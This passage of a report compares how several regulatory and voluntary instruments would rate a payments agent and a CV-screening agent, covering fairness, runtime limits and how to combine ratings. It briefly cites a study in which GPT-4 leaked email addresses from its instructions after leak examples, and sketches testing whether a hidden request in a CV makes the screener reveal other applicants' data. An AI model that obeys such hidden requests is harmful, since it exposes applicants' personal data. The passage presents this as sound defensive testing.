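The proposal has no field results yet. Its first planned trial will check whether two institutions describe the same deployment in the same words. Hsu and colleagues leave open how consistently reviewers classify agents and which measures predict incidents. For now, a profile records what someone tested better than a score does, but it has not been shown to predict losses.

### The two agents side by side

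The government rows show how the agents would be rated if a public agency ran them, and the banking row shows how they would be rated if a bank did. The ARC row uses the twelve-dimension rubric described earlier.

| Instrument | What it rates | What triggers the top class | Who assesses | Payments agent, version A | CV screener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | An agent's properties | One score of 3, or the highest autonomy level | The organisation | Tier 3 | Probably Tier 3 |
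| EU AI Act | A system's intended purpose | A banned practice; below that, a listed use or safety role | The provider, under official supervision | Not high-risk | High-risk |
| Canada's assessment | A system that helps decide about people | A score above 75% | The department | Probably outside its scope | Level depends on the answers |
| US federal test | The effect of a decision | A principal basis for a decision affecting rights or safety | The agency | Probably not high-impact | High-impact if recruiters rely on it |
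| NIST framework | An organisation's risk management | No classes | The organisation | No rating | No rating |
| SR 26-2 | Banks' quantitative models | Not applicable to these agents | The bank, subject to examination | Out of scope | Out of scope if it uses generative AI |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks | A model's dangerous capabilities | Possible help with catastrophic harm | The developer | Depends on the model | The same, on the same model |
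| Agent Reliability Profile | Evidence that a deployment stays within limits | No risk classes | The organisation or an outside assessor | T4, including moving funds | T0, reading and recommending |

EU law and ARC rate version A differently, but they probably rate the CV screener similarly. Applications contain legally protected personal data, so an assessor could give the screener a 3 for data sensitivity, which would put it in Tier 3. An assessor who treated the CVs as only confidential, and counted only the recruiting team in the blast radius, would put it in Tier 2. Neither tier would reflect the main danger, which is that the screener could rank applicants unfairly.

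### Why the ratings disagree

The EU and government tests protect people who have little say in the decision, and money plays a small part in them. An applicant may never learn that a ranking kept them from an interview, and can't inspect the system or refuse to be ranked. The manufacturer, by contrast, chose to let version A pay its suppliers and will bear most of any loss, so lawmakers have less reason to intervene.

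That reasoning is weaker when the loss falls on somebody else. A small supplier that isn't paid for two months could go out of business, although neither its owner nor its staff chose the agent. The supplier can claim the money under ordinary contract law, but the money may come too late. A purpose-based list is simple and hard to get around by adding an approval button, but it misses harms that come from an unlisted use.

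An agent can be reliable but unfair. Suppose the CV screener shortlists 30 of 100 men and 15 of 100 equally qualified women, produces the same list every time, and never contacts an applicant or opens a file it shouldn't. It could pass every test of its operating limits while treating women unfairly. Hsu and colleagues exclude fairness from their profile for this reason, along with data governance and the adequacy of cybersecurity.

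The developers' frameworks require the least information about a deployment because they cover misuse by anyone with access to the model. A manufacturer that cited a developer's safety rating as evidence about its payments would be using it for the wrong purpose. The same goes for a vendor who advertises an agent as "not high-risk under the EU AI Act". That may be true of version A, but it doesn't help the finance director assess the £5,000 limit.

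### Combining them

For the CV screener, the manufacturer should start with EU law, because it must comply and the law identifies whose interests are at stake. It then needs a way to turn duties such as accuracy and data protection into tests. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how this can work for leaks of personal data, using published results for GPT-4-0314, a 2023 model. The model leaked email addresses placed in its instructions in 0% of trials when given no example of a leak, 51% after one example and 84% after three.

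Their method converts each rate into a severity from 0 to 5 and grades the risk by the worst result, here a 5. The figures are weak evidence about current models, but the manufacturer could use the same steps to test whether its screener reveals one applicant's details when another applicant hides a request in a CV. To check fairness, it would need a different test, such as changing only the name on otherwise identical applications.

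EU law adds little for version A, so the manufacturer would have to rely mainly on the voluntary instruments. Under ARC, the agent would go to a senior approver. GovTech's register would list specific failures to prevent, and a reliability profile would record whether the agent stayed within its limits in tests. The profile is designed to leave the organisation to decide which limits are strict enough. Without a tier or a register, the manufacturer could therefore have excellent evidence that the agent stays within a £50,000 limit, even though that limit is too high.

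An agent tested before launch also needs its limits enforced afterwards. Hsu and colleagues point to Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a model that Singapore's central bank published with industry partners in July 2026. It checks an agent's identity, authority and risk limits before each action. In the manufacturer's case, the profile would record that version A can't pay an unlisted account, the runtime check would block an attempt, and the log of blocked attempts would show whether the profile needed review.

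The manufacturer should keep these ratings separate, because different changes make them out of date. If the vendor replaces the model, the reliability profile needs new tests and the developer's rating may change, but the agent's purpose under EU law stays the same. If a manager asks the payments agent to start scoring job applicants from the same mailbox, it becomes high-risk in the EU as soon as it scores one, though its model and most of its permissions may stay the same.
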